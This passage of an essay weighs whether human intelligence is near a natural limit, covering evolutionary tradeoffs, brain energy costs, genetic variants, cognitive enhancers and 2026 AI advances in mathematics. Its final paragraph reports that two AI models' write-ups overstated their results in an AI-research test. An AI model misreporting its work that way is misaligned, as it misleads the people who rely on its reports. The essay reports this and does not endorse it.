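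A reader replied that tradeoffs have not stopped people from being better than lizards at solving a huge variety of problems. Tradeoffs are unavoidable only for a design on the Pareto frontier, where no measure can improve without loss on another, and people may be far from it. The reader added that software can rearrange itself for each task, which a body cannot do. Hoel wrote the essay in 2017. He has since conceded that single AI systems now do well at many tasks and that human-level AI will probably arrive within a lifetime, but he still rules out superintelligence.

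One formal definition of intelligence does have a maximum. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score an agent π by how well it does in every computable environment μ, giving more weight to simple environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V is the reward that the agent expects to collect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The score lies between 0 and 1. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers whether people might already be near the top of this scale. He doubts it and sees no good argument for it, but cannot rule it out.

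Hutter uses chess as an example of a field with a limit that nobody reaches. Perfect play exists, but no computer can work it out. Ratings give a rough measure of how far play can improve beyond the best people. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has achieved, while the best programs are rated at around 3,600 on their own lists. The two scales do not match exactly, but with a gap of 700 rating points, Carlsen would score less than 2% in a match.

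### Costs that a machine does not pay

Many of the drawbacks of a larger brain come from having a body. At rest, the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy in adults and 60 to 65% in newborns. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of Fox's article, describes the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's theory of how the brain's energy needs limited our ancestors. The other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and already spend up to eight hours a day finding food, so they could not support many more. Humans have 86 billion, which Herculano-Houzel thinks they can support because cooking gets more calories out of food.

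Herculano-Houzel dates cooking to about 1.5 million years ago, roughly when brains began to grow quickly, although the oldest widely accepted traces of fire in a cave are only about a million years old. If she is right, the energy available from food limited the size of ape brains, and that limit rose as soon as cooking provided more energy. A data centre can use millions of times as much power as a human body.

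The birth canal also restricts the size of a baby's head, and finishing more of the brain's growth after birth leaves the child helpless for longer. Bostrom and Sandberg note that modern obstetrics and safer childhoods have already relaxed both constraints. They think a treatment that modestly increased brain growth before birth would pass their evolutionary optimality challenge, because it is clear why the extra growth would have been harmful in the past. They also report a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in people. Size therefore accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ability, so a larger brain would not guarantee greater ability.

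Inventors also share the benefits of their ideas with their neighbours. Suppose that a slightly larger brain reduces its owner's expected offspring by 1%, and that the owner invents a trap that raises everyone's expected offspring in the band by 5%. The inventor ends up about 4% better off and the neighbours 5%, so the inventor's genes become less common within the band. The genes can still spread if the neighbours are close relatives or if the whole band outcompetes others, but selection for inventiveness is much weaker than the value of inventions would suggest. A company that trains a clever model does not have this problem, because it can charge for what the model produces.

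### Whether intelligence is an advantage at all

The argument also assumes that more intelligence would have been useful. Klotz questions this in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026). Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Studies of mass extinctions find that the survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food or live in burrows, and none of the studies lists intelligence as a factor. Larger-brained birds are less likely to die in a given year, but larger-brained mammal species are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young and raise them slowly. Klotz adds that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to its own species, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

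The comparison with horseshoe crabs is not quite fair, because they are a lineage of species, whereas *Homo sapiens* is one species, and a typical mammal species lasts only about a million years. Klotz also picks lineages known to have survived, but more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of those lacked general intelligence too. Klotz cites a census of the world's biomass in which humans are a negligible fraction, but the same census found that people outweigh all wild mammals by nearly ten to one. Klotz accepts that no species with human-level intelligence has yet been through a mass extinction. In 2022 NASA deliberately changed the orbit of a small asteroid, though the one that killed the dinosaurs was vastly heavier.

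Klotz concludes that even well-aligned artificial general intelligence might be dangerous, and that its makers have a duty of caution. The paper also bears on whether human intelligence is near a limit. If the benefits of flexible intelligence rarely outweigh its drawbacks, few lineages were ever under pressure to become cleverer, so the absence of anything cleverer than people is weak evidence that it cannot exist. The extinction figures add little to this argument, because selection favours traits that benefit individuals even when those traits harm the lineage later. The brain's energy use is more relevant because it affects each animal immediately. In a stable environment where simple habits work, a larger brain uses more food without any benefit to the animal.

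### The least intelligence that can start a civilisation

Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* argues that humans are probably near the minimum intelligence needed to build a technological civilisation. Our ancestors became more intelligent gradually over about five million years. Once they were intelligent enough to start a civilisation, it developed far faster than evolution could change them. If less intelligence had been enough, civilisation would have begun earlier, among less intelligent people. It would be a strange coincidence if the minimum needed for civilisation were also the maximum that physics allows.

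Farming began about 12,000 years ago, or 480 generations. A gene variant would have needed a reproductive advantage of about 2% or more to spread from 0.01% of the population to half of it in that time, according to the formula for how variants spread. Evolution has therefore had little opportunity to change people much since farming began.

The argument is weaker on when people crossed the threshold. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming appeared independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. This suggests that people had long been clever enough to farm but needed a better climate. Brains had also reached about their present size by 200,000 years ago. The most natural explanation is that the disadvantages of a larger brain had come to equal its advantages. That is good evidence that brain size had reached a balance for foragers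 with human bodies, but not that minds in general can't be more intelligent.

*How Smart Are Humans?* presents the best case that human intelligence is near a limit. People can go to space only because language lets each generation build on the last, so such achievements exaggerate how much cleverer they are than other animals. If people have language and are otherwise perhaps 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, then most of the gap comes from language, a step that nobody can repeat, and the brain's methods may already be close to the best available. AI would then reach the level of human geniuses but not go far beyond it.

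Readers replied that language is a crude way to share knowledge. Training a student to the level of a great scientist takes decades and usually fails, whereas anyone with the files can copy a trained AI system in minutes. One reader pointed out that 10,000 copies of a genius, each running 10,000 times faster, would be godlike enough. Together they would do 100 million researcher-years of thinking every year, about 11 times as much as all the world's researchers. They would still have to wait for experiments, as Kelly stresses, because faster thinking does not make cells grow faster. The author agreed that AI systems would have these advantages, but argued that people could more easily control systems whose power came from computing resources than systems that kept finding better ways to think.

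### Signs that selection had not finished

People differ in their genes for intelligence, but most should have nearly the same ones if selection had already pushed human intelligence to its limit. Twin studies in rich countries attribute at least half of the differences in adults' IQ scores to genes. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the DNA of about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence, each with a very small effect.

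Selection spreads a genetic variant slowly when the variant's effect is small. Suppose that a variant raises intelligence by 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 IQ points, and that people one standard deviation higher in intelligence once had 5% more children. The variant's advantage is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. At that rate, it takes about 230,000 years to spread from 0.01% of people to half of them, which is most of the time our species has existed.

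These variants also imply that human intelligence could go far beyond any level yet seen. If n variants have equal effects and half of all gene copies carry the better version of each, the best possible combination lies √(2n) standard deviations above the average. For 1,000 variants that is about 45, while a one-in-a-million person is fewer than five above. The figure should not be taken literally, because effects measured in ordinary people may not simply add up, and some variants may do harm in other ways.

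Selective breeding shows both how far such extrapolations can go and what problems can arise. At eight weeks, chickens of a 2005 commercial breed weighed 4.6 times as much as chickens of a 1957 breed given the same feed, but modern meat chickens are prone to leg and heart problems.

Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues reported on the DNA of more than 8,000 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years. Variants that are associated today with higher intelligence test scores and more years of schooling became more common over that period. The researchers warn that it is unclear what these variants did for people who never went to school. In modern Iceland, variants associated with more schooling have been getting rarer, because people who carry them have slightly fewer children. So selection was still acting on these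 variants recently, but it does not steadily favour higher intelligence.

Birds are the clearest sign of room for improvement. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Pavel Němec and colleagues counted neurons in the brains of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds had about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 3.1 billion neurons in a 21-gram brain. At that density, a human-sized brain would hold about 210 billion, though neuron density in birds falls somewhat as their brains get larger. In 2022 Kaya von Eugen and colleagues found that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose as a typical mammalian neuron.

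Fox's article treats the densely packed neurons of primates as a great advance on those of other mammals, but birds' neurons are packed even more densely. Mammals cannot easily evolve the same arrangement, because the two lineages separated more than 300 million years ago and their brains are organised differently. The primate brain is therefore probably a local optimum, and a better one exists using the same biological material.

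### The Algernon argument

The argument is much more reliable when applied to simple changes to the existing human brain. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) states that "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." It is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", whose surgically increased intelligence does not last. If one mutation could make people much cleverer without a drawback, it would already have spread, so any simple change that works probably has a serious side effect.

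The writer Gwern Branwen applied the idea to supplements and drugs in a 2010 essay, "The Algernon Argument", and was sceptical that most of them make healthy people cleverer, with stimulants as the main exception. One objection is that humans have evolved to make very few chemicals, and some that we don't make, such as penicillin and caffeine, are useful. But the argument still applies if the body could have produced the same effect by its own means. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking the receptors for a molecule that makes them sleepy. A mutation that made those receptors less sensitive would have a similar effect, so selection presumably could have made people more wakeful but did not.

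The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked in 2011 why people are not cleverer already, and answered that mental abilities involve two kinds of tradeoff. The first is within a single task. Somebody working on a problem has to decide when to give up and try something else, and persisting for too long is as wasteful as giving up too soon. In one of their examples, the return from t seconds on one goal is 1 − e^(−0.6t), and switching to another takes five seconds. The average return is

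(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

which is highest when t is about 2.9 seconds. A drug that doubled persistence to 5.8 seconds would lower performance by about 14%. A distractible person who gave up after one second would benefit from the same drug.

This pattern appears in experiments. Hills and Hertwig cite a trial in which modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, helped only volunteers with lower IQs. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested 40 healthy people on a placebo and on three prescription stimulants, including modafinil, asking them to choose the most valuable set of items that fitted within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent more time and made more moves, but the sets they chose were worth slightly less. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

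The other kind of tradeoff is between abilities. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man with a seemingly limitless memory who found faces hard to recognise because he noticed every change of expression. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group gave mice extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor, and the mice learned faster and remembered longer. Two years later, other researchers found that such mice were also more sensitive to lasting pain.

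Yudkowsky lists several exceptions to the rule. Some side effects reduce reproductive fitness but don't matter to people. Engineers can also combine changes that would each be harmful alone, a combination that natural selection would take far too long to produce.

Iodine looks like another exception, because giving it to deficient mothers and children can prevent a loss of around 12 IQ points. In a discussion of *the evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement*, one commenter replies that this is not an enhancement and compares it to fixing a broken component. No mutation could have replaced the missing iodine, since a body cannot make an element that its food lacks.

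The argument works against pills meant to make people cleverer because they make small changes to an organ that natural selection has tested in billions of people. A neural network in a data centre is not a small change to a human brain, so Yudkowsky can consistently hold that pills will rarely make people cleverer and that machines could become far cleverer than people.

### The evidence of 2026

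For most of this debate, people argued about hypothetical minds, but machines have now surpassed the best human work in some of the hardest intellectual fields. The top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

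Benchmark problems have known answers, so solving an open problem is a stronger test. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company published the proof that month, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

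On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with versions in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the releases that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question dates from the late 1970s and concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Calculating the determinant takes roughly n³ steps for a table with n rows. The permanent is defined in almost the same way, with every minus sign changed to a plus, but the proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method based on addition and multiplication can calculate it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n.

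The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the most instructive case because it was itself a claim about a limit. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must set n switches to satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, but under the hypothesis some exponential growth was unavoidable. *How Smart Are Humans?* had used programs for this kind of puzzle to illustrate how a mind might run out of better methods, stating that their worst-case running time must be exponential unless P = NP.

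In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic posted its own refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. One of its internal models had found the core of the method with no human input. Whether P equals NP is still open, so 3-SAT may still be hard in a weaker sense. But many specialists had looked for better methods for decades, and many had come to treat their failure as a sign that none existed.

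A computer has checked the proof in OpenAI's refutation, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). People could therefore understand the method, although they had not found it. This is consistent with a machine that searches faster and more widely than people, and also with one that thinks in some deeper way. The difference matters less to a forecaster than it might seem, because a problem that stays unsolved for decades is out of reach in practice.

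These results go beyond what human mathematicians had achieved, but they do not show that one system can be better than people at nearly everything, as superintelligence requires. The argument from evolution was also weakest for mathematics, because proving theorems did not help our ancestors have more children. An AI that surpassed people at something natural selection favoured, such as influencing other people, would be stronger evidence against the argument.

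There is a little evidence of that kind. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in about 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. But the human debaters were ordinary volunteers, so this does not show that a machine can outdo the most persuasive people.

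Research on AI itself is another field where people were still ahead. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.
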